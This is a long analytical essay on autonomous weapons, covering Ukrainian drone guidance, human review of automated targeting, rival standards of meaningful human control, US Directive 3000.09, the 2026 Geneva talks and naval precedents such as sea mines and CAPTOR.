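Ukraine relies on drones in its war far more than any American programme does so far. *Human vs. Machine*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, cites Ukrainian officials as saying that drones accounted for more than 80% of all enemy targets destroyed by the end of 2025. In February 2025, Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, attributed 60% to 70% of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment to drones. The later figure comes from one of the warring sides, but drone use was growing fast enough that both figures could be right.

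Most of this is purely remote piloting. A pilot wearing video goggles flies a small drone, sometimes costing as little as $400, towards a vehicle or a group of soldiers and steers it into them. The same person finds and chooses the target and guides the drone until it hits or the video feed cuts out.

Watling and Reynolds estimated that 60% to 80% of Ukrainian attack drones flown this way failed to reach their target, depending on the part of the front and the pilot's skill. The last stretch of the flight is often the hardest, because jamming is heaviest there and a low-flying drone easily loses its link behind trees or buildings.

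Terminal guidance takes over that stretch. The pilot still flies the drone to the area, searches with its camera and marks a target on the screen. The drone then keeps the target in view and steers itself into it, with or without a link. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reported in March 2025 that this guidance raised the rate of successful attacks from 10–20% to 70–80%. On those figures, a unit would need five to ten hand-flown drones for each hit, but fewer than two with guidance.

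The gain may be smaller than that. If 60% to 80% of hand-flown drones fail to arrive, then 20% to 40% do arrive, and guidance would improve on that by a factor of about two to four, compared with roughly four to eight on Bondar's figures. The estimates don't measure quite the same thing, since a drone can reach its target without disabling it. Jamming can also bring down a drone before the pilot has marked a target for the guidance to follow, so a success rate that covers only drones with a marked target will be higher than one that covers every launch. Even a doubling would matter a great deal to an army that buys drones by the million.

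According to Bondar's report, about 10,000 of the nearly 2 million drones Ukraine bought in 2024, or 0.5%, had AI guidance. The share has probably grown since. The Cipher Brief still describes full autonomy as rare in Ukraine, and reports that most systems use automation to make the final approach, navigate through jamming or avoid collisions, but not to choose targets.

The pilot does everything until they mark the target. After that, they can call off the attack only if the link still works and the drone accepts a cancellation. Without both, the pilot is in much the same position as a crew that has dropped a guided bomb. The strike usually follows within seconds, so the situation has little time to change, but the drone's software can still lose the marked vehicle behind smoke and pick up a similar one next to it.

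Drone operators have strong reasons to want more distance from the fighting. The Cipher Brief reports that a Ukrainian brigade lost up to 70% of its drone operators in one week to Rubicon, an elite Russian drone unit. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's defence minister, wants to remove operators from the battlefield, first by letting them control drones from anywhere in the country and ultimately by making the drones fully autonomous.

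Moving the pilot to a distant city makes the pilot safer, but the pilot still controls the vehicle remotely, over a longer and more vulnerable link. Ukraine's armed ground robots already work this way. In late 2025 they held frontline positions for 45 days while people controlled them from safe locations, so the phrase "robot army" is misleading if it suggests machines deciding for themselves. The robots also needed reloading every 48 hours.

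### Sorting the systems

The table sorts these systems by who steers them and who selects their targets.

| System | Who steers | Who selects the target |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-flown attack drone, Ukraine | A pilot, all the way | The pilot |
| Attack drone with terminal guidance, Ukraine | A pilot, then the drone for the last stretch | The pilot, by marking it |
| Armed ground robot, Ukraine | A remote operator | The operator |
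| Octopus interceptor drone, Ukraine | The drone during the interception | The drone, within rules set beforehand |
| YFQ-44A and YFQ-42A, United States | The aircraft, following a person's orders | A person, according to the Air Force |

The American jets cost far more than Octopus, a drone that Ukraine built to destroy other drones, and they steer themselves from take-off to landing, but they officially have less freedom over targets. The entry for the ground robots is based on the assumption that the person controlling the robot also chooses its targets, as is normally the case with remote control. The last row is based on the Air Force's stated policy because neither jet has been used in combat.

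Terminal guidance is the hardest case to classify. In terms of who decides on the attack, a drone that uses it is closer to a hand-flown drone than to Octopus, because its goal is a single object the pilot is looking at, and it has no area to search and no conditions to judge. On a strict reading, though, terminal guidance would count as mission-level command for the last few seconds.

### When approval becomes thin

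The Cipher Brief argues that people in Ukraine can have the formal right to approve every attack but still decide very little, because targets are too numerous or too fast for anyone to examine properly. Its main example is Avengers, software that searches video from drones and cameras for Russian equipment and can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week. Avengers doesn't fire anything. People check the targets, decide which are worth scarce ammunition, and handle the risk of escalation.

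One analyst working 40 hours a week would have 12 seconds to check each of the 12,000 weekly detections. Fifty analysts would have ten minutes for each, enough for a careful look at most vehicles. The article doesn't give the number of people checking, so the total doesn't establish that approval is cursory. The total also includes everything the software finds, which is more than Ukraine can strike. The most important reviewers are those who check the targets chosen for attack, and they have fewer to get through.

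The article's warning is plausible, but it doesn't measure how carefully anyone checks. More direct evidence comes from Gaza, which the article mentions in passing. In April 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that marked people as suspected militants. Officers said they sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike, mainly to check that the person was a man, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said its analysts examined each target independently.

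Six anonymous officers can't establish how the whole army worked. If their account is right, though, the short review time was only part of the problem. Even a ten-minute check that a target is male would catch almost none of the errors that mattered, such as flagging a civilian man who had a militant's old phone. Human approval is a meaningful check only if the reviewer looks at something that could show the machine is wrong.

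The Octopus interceptor detects and destroys incoming drones without a human approving each interception, sometimes within fractions of a second. The Cipher Brief calls this supervised autonomy, but a supervisor can't notice, understand and veto an interception in that time, so in practice people are out of the loop for each one. They control whether to switch the system on, where it operates and which rules it follows.

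There is a good case for accepting this, because waiting for approval in a mass attack could let drones through to kill the people below, and an incoming attack drone has nobody on board. The remaining dangers are hitting a friendly drone, hitting a crewed aircraft flying at the wrong height, and dropping wreckage on a street. Commanders can reduce the first two by keeping their own aircraft out of the area, so a decision made hours earlier is more useful than a veto during the attack.

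Humans may approve targets more carefully with cheap hand-flown drones than with any of the other weapons described here. The pilot handles one target at a time and watches it during the approach, often for more than 20 seconds. Terminal guidance preserves most of that scrutiny as long as each pilot flies one drone. If it lets one person launch ten in quick succession, each target will get a fraction of the attention, even though a human still marks every one.

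The Cipher Brief suggests treating an approval rate near 100% under heavy load as a warning sign, and regularly auditing how often people overrule the software. That would help, but the approval rate is hard to interpret on its own. If the software is right 98% of the time, careful reviewers should approve about 98% of its targets. A better test would be to insert known errors into the queue, with safeguards to prevent anyone from firing on them, and count how many the reviewers catch. Airports already test baggage screeners this way, using images of fake weapons.

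## Whether a mission order can give meaningful human control

A reviewer who spends 20 seconds checking that a target is male approves the attack but controls little about it. In 2013 the British campaign group Article 36 began to demand "meaningful human control" over weapons, to rule out both such empty approval and attacks by machines with no human involvement. The main definitions of this phrase and of rival phrases lead to different conclusions about a vehicle that attacks under a mission order.

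### Four standards

Article 36 applies its standard to individual attacks. In a 2016 paper for the group, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes argued that a person who presses "fire" whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding what is happening, isn't in control. In their view, the technology has to be predictable, reliable and transparent, and its user needs accurate information about the aim, the weapon and the surroundings. They also held that a person must be able to act in time and that someone must be accountable for the result.

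The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a definition of meaningful human control in 2018 that doesn't require anyone at the controls. Their "tracking" condition is that the system responds to the human reasons that matter in the situation. If children near a target would be a reason for the commander to hold fire, the vehicle has to hold fire when children are there. Their "tracing" condition is that at least one person who designed or uses the system understands what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Tracking can fail even when a person is steering, for example if a pilot sees the children but the command to turn away reaches the drone two seconds too late.

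American policy is looser. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level depends on the case. Horowitz, who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, explains the phrase in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) as an informed human decision before the use of force, which keeps someone accountable and the attack lawful. Horowitz writes that the US government has consistently opposed the phrase "meaningful human control" because it implies closer supervision than many existing guided weapons receive.

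Some of America's allies are less wary of the term "meaningful human control". According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, British doctrine accepts it but says such control comes from "context-appropriate human involvement", which is nearly as flexible as the American wording.

In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the International Committee of the Red Cross, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) turn the question into practical limits. For them, the core problem is that something in the surroundings triggers an autonomous weapon, so its user doesn't choose the exact target, time or place of the attack. Users can compensate in three ways. They can limit the weapon's targets, area and operating time. They can choose or clear the surroundings, for example by using the weapon only where there are no civilians.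 They can also supervise the weapon and intervene. With enough of these measures, the user should be reasonably certain of the weapon's effects and able to limit them as the law requires.

A weapon can meet one of these standards and fail another. Suppose an informed officer launches a well-tested missile that will attack any enemy bomber it finds in a combat zone. The launch meets the American standard as Horowitz reads it, but under a strict reading of Article 36's standard, nobody controlled the attack on any particular bomber.

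### The case against attacking under a mission order

Critics of such weapons don't have to claim that machines are inaccurate. Their argument can run like this:

1. Meaningful control over an attack requires a person to judge that attack in the circumstances in which it takes place.
2. People write a mission order before they know those circumstances.
3. A vehicle that selects and attacks targets under such an order, with no further approval, therefore escapes meaningful human control.

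An order to destroy ammunition trucks covers a truck standing in an empty field at noon and the same truck standing next to a clinic an hour later. The law of war requires an attacker to weigh the truck's military value against the expected harm to civilians, and the answer may differ between the two cases. Even if the vehicle recognises ammunition trucks perfectly, nobody has judged whether destroying the one next to the clinic is worth the danger to civilians there.

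The argument doesn't apply to most uses of mission-level command, such as letting a CCA steer itself but requiring a pilot to approve each shot, or sending a REMUS only to map the seabed.

### Judgement before the attack

Armed forces usually make at least some of the judgements about an attack in advance. Horowitz imagines a missile that uses computer vision to find its own target after launch, in a place where jamming prevents communication. Nobody can call it back, but a commander has authorised the use of force and an operator has decided to fire. Existing radar-guided missiles work much the same way, with a less capable seeker.

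The law also places duties on people who judge in advance. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977), "those who plan or decide upon an attack" must, among other things, do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. But the protocol requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. If the vehicle has no communications link, only its own software can detect this.

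Several people judging at different stages may together know more than one pilot does. Engineers who tested the software know how often it mistakes a bus for a truck. The planner knows what the area usually contains, and the operator may know that a market opened there this morning. But even if they all do their jobs well, they can overlook the clinic because each assumes that someone else has thought about it.

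There is some evidence that people don't always exercise this judgement at the design stage. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress. The office asked officials about ten Pentagon AI projects, including tools that identify targets. Four of the ten officials said their projects' requirements didn't align with the Pentagon's own principles for responsible AI. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use. The division that helps teach these principles had filled three of its ten authorised posts.

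The survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage. Six officials also said their teams had identified risks in operational use, as careful teams should. The survey doesn't show that any of these systems is unsafe. But anyone who relies on the designers' judgement to make up for human judgement that is missing later needs evidence that the designers exercised it, and for several of these projects that evidence is poor.

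Whether a mission order gives meaningful human control also depends heavily on what counts as one attack. If a commander sends a vehicle to destroy tanks in a valley for ten minutes, it seems natural to call the whole mission one attack and to say that the commander judged it. If the vehicle patrols a coast for a month and sinks five ships, the same reasoning would make one decision cover five sinkings weeks apart. Article 36's focus on individual attacks would mean little if commanders could define an attack that broadly.

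The first premise is too strong if it requires a judgement at the moment of the attack, since that would rule out a guided bomb dropped on coordinates the crew had just checked. It is more convincing if it requires only that the circumstances someone judged were close enough to those of the actual attack.

### How much a planner can know

How close a planner can get depends largely on the limits in the order. Suppose a vehicle may attack tanks in an area that farm vehicles enter at random, on average once every ten hours. Its software mistakes one farm vehicle in 100 for a tank. These figures are invented, but they show how the risk grows:

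expected wrongful attacks = farm vehicles per hour × hours × share mistaken for tanks

| Order lasts | Expected farm vehicles | Expected wrongful attacks | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.017 | 0.00017 | About 1 in 6,000 |
| 1 day | 2.4 | 0.024 | 2.4% |
| 3 weeks | 50.4 | 0.504 | 40% |

The software is equally good in every row. A planner can be nearly certain that no farmer will die when authorising ten minutes, but not when authorising three weeks. Shrinking the area would help too, because fewer farm vehicles would enter it. The American directive similarly requires testing to give enough confidence that a weapon will complete its attacks within a time and area consistent with what its commander and operator intended. If the weapon can't, it has to stop or get further input from an operator.

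This arithmetic uses average traffic on an ordinary day, so it is a poor guide to other conditions. Fighting can send a whole village down the road at once. Software that mistakes one tractor for a tank may make the same mistake with the next 20 of that model, and an enemy may set up decoys to provoke mistakes. A vehicle that has lost satellite navigation may also fail to detect that it has left its area, although its clock should still work.

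Such surprises are less likely on a "cleaner" battlefield, and Horowitz's rule of thumb is that the cleaner the battlefield, the easier autonomous weapons are to justify. Software that identifies warships or military aircraft has fewer things to confuse them with, whereas an autonomous tank could encounter almost anything. Horowitz expects such a tank to need a lot of human oversight and a narrower range of missions.

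The second premise is therefore true of every order, but it is a much more serious problem for some than for others. A planner never knows the exact circumstances of a later attack, but may still know enough if the time is short and the area is small and recently observed.

### When a pilot's control is nominal

Another problem with the argument is that steering or approving each attack doesn't always give people more control. The Patriot's operators had a veto, but too little time and too poor a display to make much use of it. A planner who has studied an area for two days may know far more about what will happen there than an operator in that position.

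Remote piloting can also go badly wrong when there is plenty of time. In August 2021, an American drone crew and the people directing it followed a white Toyota around Kabul for about eight hours, believing its driver was preparing a bomb. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. The crew fired a missile that killed ten civilians, including Ahmadi and seven children. The Air Force's inspector general attributed the mistake partly to confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for existing beliefs.

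The Patriot case supports the claim that control can be nominal, but the Kabul strike was a different kind of failure. In Kabul, people had the time and the means to call off the attack, and they used their control to do the wrong thing, which shows that control doesn't guarantee a good decision. Control still gave them eight hours in which someone could have raised a doubt, and a mission order with no link would have taken away that chance.

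Critics can also accept that much human approval is a formality and still reject mission orders. They can argue that a 20-second check is a reason to demand a better check and doesn't make an attack with no check acceptable. This seems right, but a comparison of ways of using force has to consider how soldiers really use them, and a tightly limited order may involve more human thought about the target than a rushed approval does.

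Some people think it is wrong in itself for a machine to pick which human being to kill, however tight its limits and even if it picks exactly those a careful soldier would have picked. Boulanin and colleagues note that ethical concerns may justify extra constraints on weapons that target people. Such constraints also have a practical reason, since a tank is recognisable from most angles, but telling a combatant from a civilian with a rifle or a soldier trying to surrender often depends on behaviour and context. Horowitz also considers attacks on individuals harder to justify than attacks on ships or planes.

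### Four orders

The standards are easier to compare when applied to particular orders. Of the four vehicles in the table, only the last two choose what to attack.

| Order | Article 36 | Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | US directive | SIPRI and Red Cross scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search a coast and report military vehicles | No attack to control | Met if people understand the reports' limits | Doesn't apply to an unarmed vehicle | No force to limit |
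| Strike one identified radar | Met if the information is current | Met if the planner's reasons still hold on arrival | Semi-autonomous, so no senior review | Met with a short time limit |
| Attack any tank in a small area for ten minutes | Disputed | Depends on what the software can recognise | Allowed after senior review | Met in empty desert, not in a town |
| Wait on the seabed for weeks and attack a ship that matches a sound signature | Not met | Very probably not met | Not prohibited | Not met without further measures |

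The search order is the easiest case because a mistake by the vehicle doesn't immediately hurt anyone, but the vehicle's report may still lead to a strike. If the vehicle sends only "tank here" without a picture, the person who approves the strike depends entirely on the vehicle's classification. US lawmakers have noticed the problem, and a House committee's bill would have the Pentagon extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

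When a person has selected one radar as the target, the vehicle controls only how it reaches and hits that radar. Under the directive, a weapon is semi-autonomous if it is meant to engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Terminal guidance in Ukraine fits this definition.

A person can still choose the wrong target, and the vehicle will then attack it. Early in the 2026 war with Iran, American forces hit a school in Minab, next to a Revolutionary Guards naval base. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* gives an estimate of 120 children killed. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* attributes the strike to reportedly outdated data that labeled the school a military facility. Neither account suggests that an autonomous vehicle chose the school. An order to strike one object needs an expiry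 date for the information behind it, and preferably a check on arrival that the object still looks as the planner expected.

The standards differ most on the ten-minute order. Under the American definitions, changing the target from one radar to "any tank" makes the weapon autonomous, because nobody selected the particular tanks. An operator who sees five tanks on a display and sends the vehicle after those five has selected a specific group, but it is much harder to say whether that is true of an operator who sends it after whatever tanks are in the valley, believing there are five. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that disagreement over what "autonomous weapons" means has become a critical gap as the Pentagon adds AI to its weapons.

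Navies have used something close to a ten-minute order for decades. The Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that the US Navy has used since 1980, can engage incoming missiles and aircraft by itself once an operator switches on its automatic mode. Horowitz cites it as a case of human judgement without a human decision on every shot, and says the Navy has used it safely. But during an exercise in 1996, a Phalanx on the Japanese destroyer *Yūgiri* shot down an American aircraft that was towing a practice target. Both crew members ejected and survived. The gun had worked as designed, but investigators concluded that an officer had given the order to fire before the aircraft was out of range.

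Attacking tanks raises questions that attacking missiles doesn't, because tanks have people inside. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons. A crew may climb out and surrender, or an ambulance may arrive to collect the wounded. These are reasons to hold fire, and software that recognises only tanks can't respond to them. The planner can make such events unlikely by setting a short time limit and choosing empty terrain, but in a town the vehicle would need to recognise far more than tanks.

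Horowitz's future CCA, which may attack any enemy bomber in an active war zone without asking permission, falls between these cases. Bombers are distinctive and there are few bystanders in the sky, but a war zone is much larger than a valley, and Horowitz gives no time limit. Under Boulanin and colleagues' scheme, the planner would probably have to add a time limit and a rule keeping the aircraft out of civilian air corridors.

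Time is the main problem for the weapon on the seabed, because its planner can't know in January which ships will sail past in February. The target's sister ship may belong to a neutral navy and sound nearly the same. The target may be carrying survivors of a shipwreck. The two countries may even have signed a ceasefire, and no one could notify a submerged weapon that has no communications link.

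Planners can fix some of these problems. They could have the weapon disarm itself after two days, or have it report a match and wait for permission, so that a person decides whether it attacks. They could also keep it unarmed until it receives a coded signal. Sending that signal weeks later would let a commander reconsider the order in current circumstances. Without such measures, the seabed weapon clearly fails both Article 36's standard and that of Boulanin and colleagues. The American directive still wouldn't prohibit it, and if the weapon legally counted as a mine, it wouldn't even require senior review, because the directive doesn't apply to mines.

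### When the order was sound and the result was not

Suppose a vehicle carrying out the ten-minute order destroys a combine harvester and kills the farmer driving it. The planner had checked the valley an hour earlier, the software had passed its tests, and the commander had good reason to expect only tanks. In his 2007 paper *Killer Robots*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that nobody could fairly be blamed for such a death, because the programmers didn't choose the target, the commander couldn't have predicted it, and punishing a machine makes no sense. He concluded that it is wrong to use weapons that can kill without anyone being fairly held responsible.

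Governments reply that responsibility stays with people. In 2019 the UN's group of experts on these weapons agreed, in principles that Boulanin and colleagues quote, that "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". A Pentagon official told NOTUS that the operator and the chain of command are responsible for the lawful use of AI. Horowitz says the commander who authorised the mission is accountable. Under the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), commanders and heads of agencies remain accountable at every level for meeting their legal obligations.

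These statements establish who must account for what happened, but not who is to blame. A commander can explain the decision, show the records and accept changes to procedure without having done anything wrong. Criminal guilt usually requires more, such as intent or recklessness, and a commander who had good reason to trust the order showed neither. The doctrine of command responsibility doesn't apply either, because it makes commanders liable for crimes by subordinates that they should have prevented or punished, and a vehicle can't commit a crime.

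A state can be responsible even when no individual is guilty. If the attack broke the law of war, the state owes reparation for what its armed forces did. If the attack was a lawful accident, the farmer's family may have no legal claim, although governments sometimes pay compensation without admitting fault.

Sparrow's responsibility gap also arises when people choose the targets. Nobody blames a bomber crew when a bomb's tail fin jams and the bomb lands on a house. The Pentagon disciplined nobody after the Kabul strike, even though people had chosen the target and watched it for hours. Unlike the bomb, though, the vehicle in the valley had no broken parts and hit what it was aiming at.

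The people who approved the weapon may have known that this would happen sooner or later. If tests showed one wrongful attack per 1,000 missions and the air force flies 2,000, it should expect about two. Someone decided that this error rate was low enough, even though nobody chose the farmer as a target. In the United States, that decision would belong partly to the three senior officials who must approve most new autonomous weapons before troops receive them. Holding them responsible seems fairer than blaming the planner, who was told that the software was reliable, or the operator, who pressed the button.

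In practice, people often blame whoever was nearest when something went wrong. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Before a mission, an armed force could name the people who vouch for the target information, the software's test results and the limits in the order. After a death, investigators could then find out which of these was wrong. If none was, someone deliberately accepted the risk of that death and can at least be asked to defend the decision.

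Such an investigation needs records of what the vehicle detected and why it attacked. A bill that the US Senate's Armed Services Committee approved in June 2026 would require them. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the bill would also set up a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses matter because wrongful attacks should be rare, and investigators should not have to wait for enough of them to find a pattern.

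### Directive 3000.09 and the changes around it

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and the current version in January 2023. The directive does not prohibit any type of autonomous weapon. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development starts, and again before the military fields them. Section 4 sets out what reviewers check, including whether commanders could use the weapon lawfully.

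Semi-autonomous weapons, which include most guided weapons today, do not need the senior review. Supervised systems that defend bases, crewed ships or deployed uncrewed vehicles are also exempt from it, as long as they attack objects and not people. The directive excludes mines and weapons that an operator guides by hand, such as those steered through a wire.

Horowitz writes that the directive does not require a human "in the loop" and that its drafters left those words out on purpose. Even officials misdescribe this, as the Pentagon official who spoke to NOTUS did in saying that, under the directive, a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities. Horowitz would drop talk of "loops" because it suggests that someone is watching throughout, which isn't true even of many ordinary weapons.

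Some other Pentagon documents go further towards autonomy. The revised targeting doctrine approved in April 2026 describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's account of a Bloomberg report. That would move people from in the loop to on the loop. The Pentagon responded that its AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. Both can be true, since the response was about current systems.

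A Pentagon memo of January 2026 may well signal a change of attitude, but it doesn't seem to have removed the requirement for appropriate human judgement from the directive, since Liang still describes the requirement as established policy in the summer of 2026. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) claims that the memo "apparently removed" it.

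On 5 June 2026, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. The deadline passed in early September, and the 2023 version still appears to be the latest published.

Congress may settle part of the question. The Senate committee's bill would require that people be able to supervise an autonomous weapon, and that the weapon have a means of intervention or termination and a fail-safe that allows manual control. A strict reading would exclude any weapon that attacks after losing its link, though a looser one might accept a timer that ends the mission. NOTUS points out that the bill doesn't specify what human judgement would involve, so "appropriate" could stay as vague in law as it is in policy. Liang considered the bill's path through Congress uncertain, and the House version leaves more to the Pentagon.

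### Geneva, November 2026

International talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members began their five-yearly review conference in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Beforehand, the treaty's group of experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on whether it should be binding.

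The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. The experts will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument and then recommend its legal form, according to the Turkish broadcaster Anews. The mandate uses "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", Yeni Şafak reports in *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. "Negotiate" would have suggested that states had already decided to write a treaty.

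Most states wanted more than this. NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) names Brazil, Austria and New Zealand among seven countries that proposed negotiations on a binding agreement. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 countries in favour of a treaty. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua, citing the Guardian, lists Ukraine among those that supported a protocol or were open to one, even though the country relies heavily on drones.

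The United States and Russia opposed binding rules. According to LB.ua, Russia, which had shown little interest in the subject before, also dragged out the talks. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* quotes a Russian diplomat who acknowledged in 2023 that many delegations put human control first but said Russia's priorities were "somewhat different". The convention works by consensus, so a few states can block what nearly all the others want. States that oppose new rules can point out that the existing law of war applies to these weapons, but states disagree about whether it is enough.

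Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The outcome fell short of the request by António Guterres, the UN's secretary-general, for a finished treaty by the end of 2026. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Before the conference, three campaign organisations had asked in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol banning some autonomous weapons and regulating others.

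The wording of any legal instrument would decide which mission orders it allows. The Red Cross wants states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restrict the rest, according to a second Anews report. Such rules could still allow the order to attack tanks for ten minutes, with limits, but would prohibit the same order against soldiers. The weapon that waits on the seabed for weeks would be hard to defend as predictable. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) reports that several states wanted binding language on "context-appropriate human judgment and control". A government could count careful planning before launch as such control, or insist on a person who can intervene during the attack.

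Supporters of a treaty could also go to the UN General Assembly, which doesn't need consensus. In October 2026, 163 states in one of its committees backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. A treaty negotiated there could be stricter than anything the United States and Russia would accept in Geneva, but it would bind only the states that joined it.

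## Whether the underwater case is a precedent for air and land

States that oppose new rules on autonomous weapons can cite naval practice as a precedent. Navies have used weapons beyond anyone's control for well over a century, and they have long sent out vehicles that they could not steer or call back. These states can argue that the world accepted this, and that jamming now cuts drones off from their operators much as seawater cuts off submersibles. On this argument, people should also accept mission-level command in the air and on land, even for vehicles that choose what to attack.

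In *Unmanned Mission Command*, McGeehan, a serving US Navy officer, makes the naval part of this case. Before radio, a captain whose ship was over the horizon was out of contact and acted on general orders. McGeehan quotes an admiral who complained that the telegraph made an officer abroad a "damned errand boy at the end of a telegraph wire". Future enemies will attack the Navy's communication links, so McGeehan wants commanders to relearn how to manage without constant contact, and to command autonomous vehicles the same way. But all those ships had a captain on board, so the tradition shows that navies can trust an officer who is out of contact, which is not much evidence about software. McGeehan concedes that software may lack a person's judgement in new and ambiguous situations.

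The underwater record is good evidence for letting air and land vehicles steer themselves. Underwater vehicles such as REMUS have navigated on their own for decades. The dispute is about vehicles that attack, while a drone that keeps surveying a field through jamming mostly raises questions of flight safety.

### Weapons that nobody could call back

A sea mine explodes when a ship touches it or when its sensors detect a ship's sound, magnetism or pressure. UNIDIR points out that once a mine is in the water, nobody controls when it goes off or which vessel triggers it.

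The American Mark 60 CAPTOR, short for "encapsulated torpedo", was more selective. Military Periscope describes a container that held a torpedo, a library of acoustic signatures and a device to analyse threats. It worked in four steps:

1. An aircraft or submarine laid it in deep water, as part of a barrier.
2. Its anchor sank to the seabed, and the container floated upright above it at a preset depth.
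3. Its sonar listened without making any sound, and its computer told submarines from surface ships.
4. When it detected an enemy submarine nearby, it released the torpedo, which followed the sound to the hull.

VP-4 Association's *Mk 60 CAPTOR mine* adds that the torpedo attacked only submerged targets. No human decided anything at step 4. People had chosen the place and the signatures beforehand and, according to UNIDIR, never updated the signatures once a weapon was in the water. The US Navy (2025) no longer lists CAPTOR among its mines in service, but it is developing a similar weapon called Hammerhead.

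Navies did use weapons they couldn't recall, but they rarely combined long journeys with the freedom to attack. Survey vehicles travel for hours or days but don't attack. CAPTOR attacked but stayed in place. A torpedo travels and attacks, but only for minutes.

Tärnholm and Liwång (2022), in *Military autonomous underwater vehicles*, had to invent a case in which an armed vehicle spends three weeks without human contact. It crosses a crowded archipelago, avoiding a neutral country and a demilitarised zone, to attack designated ships at an enemy harbour. An unarmed vehicle makes much the same trip to gather information. Going to the wrong harbour would waste the unarmed vehicle's mission, whereas the armed vehicle might sink a ship that doesn't belong to the enemy.

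### The conditions of 1907

"Accepted" is too generous a word for how states treated the sea mine. Nasu and Letts (2020), in *The Legal Characterization of Lethal Autonomous Maritime Systems*, trace the first treaty on mines to their unrestricted use in the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, which endangered merchant ships. In 1907, governments meeting at The Hague restricted mines that explode on contact. In the preamble, which the US State Department publishes with the rest of the text, they wrote that "the existing position of affairs makes it impossible to forbid" such mines. The main rules were:

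- An unanchored mine must become harmless at most one hour after the person who laid it ceases to control it.
- An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose.
- A torpedo must become harmless if it misses.
- States must warn shipping about anchored mines they no longer watch, as soon as military needs allow, and do their utmost to remove their mines after the war.

The convention applied only if every country in the war had joined it. Haines (2014), in *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, finds that it has never strictly applied in any war, and that it doesn't cover modern mines that react to sound or magnetism. The convention still influenced customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow as binding. Anyone who cites the sea mine in favour of autonomous drones should therefore also accept expiry times, warnings and a duty to clean up.

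The hour in the first rule starts when control ends. For a mine pushed overboard, that is when it is laid, but for a drone on a data link, the hour would start only when the link failed. *From technology to law*, an article on sea drones in the International Review of the Red Cross, proposes a rule of this kind, under which an uncrewed boat would have to neutralise itself within an hour of its operator losing control or oversight.

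The same one-hour limit would affect other vehicles very differently. A submersible that makes contact every six hours would be armed for at most one hour in six. For aircraft, an hour is far too long. A mine drifting on a one-knot current moves about 1.9 kilometres in an hour, while an attack drone flying at 150 kilometres per hour covers 150 kilometres. To stay within 1.9 kilometres, the drone would have to disarm after about 45 seconds. A rule for aircraft should probably limit the area as well as the time.

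On land, by contrast, the nearest precedent is the ban on anti-personnel mines, which, like sea mines, explode without anyone deciding to attack. More than 160 states joined the 1997 Ottawa treaty that set the ban, but the United States, Russia and China never did, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the Baltic states decided to leave. The ban is still a better guide than the sea mine to how states might view a vehicle that attacks people. Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) similarly cites earlier law as precedent for a treaty that requires human control.

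### Why CAPTOR caused no outcry

CAPTOR is a better example for supporters of autonomy. Sparrow and Lucas (2016), in *When Robots Rule the Waves?*, note that versions of it had been in use since 1979 without significant international protest. But they give three reasons not to conclude too much from this: CAPTOR stayed in one place, it had never killed a civilian, and it attacked only submarines, so crews on the surface had little to fear.

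UNIDIR also asks whether CAPTOR escaped criticism because it could hardly move. That can't be the whole explanation, since states restricted anchored contact mines in 1907 and those don't move either. The important difference is that a contact mine can sink any merchant ship, while CAPTOR's possible targets were nearly all military because very few civilian submarines work in the deep ocean.

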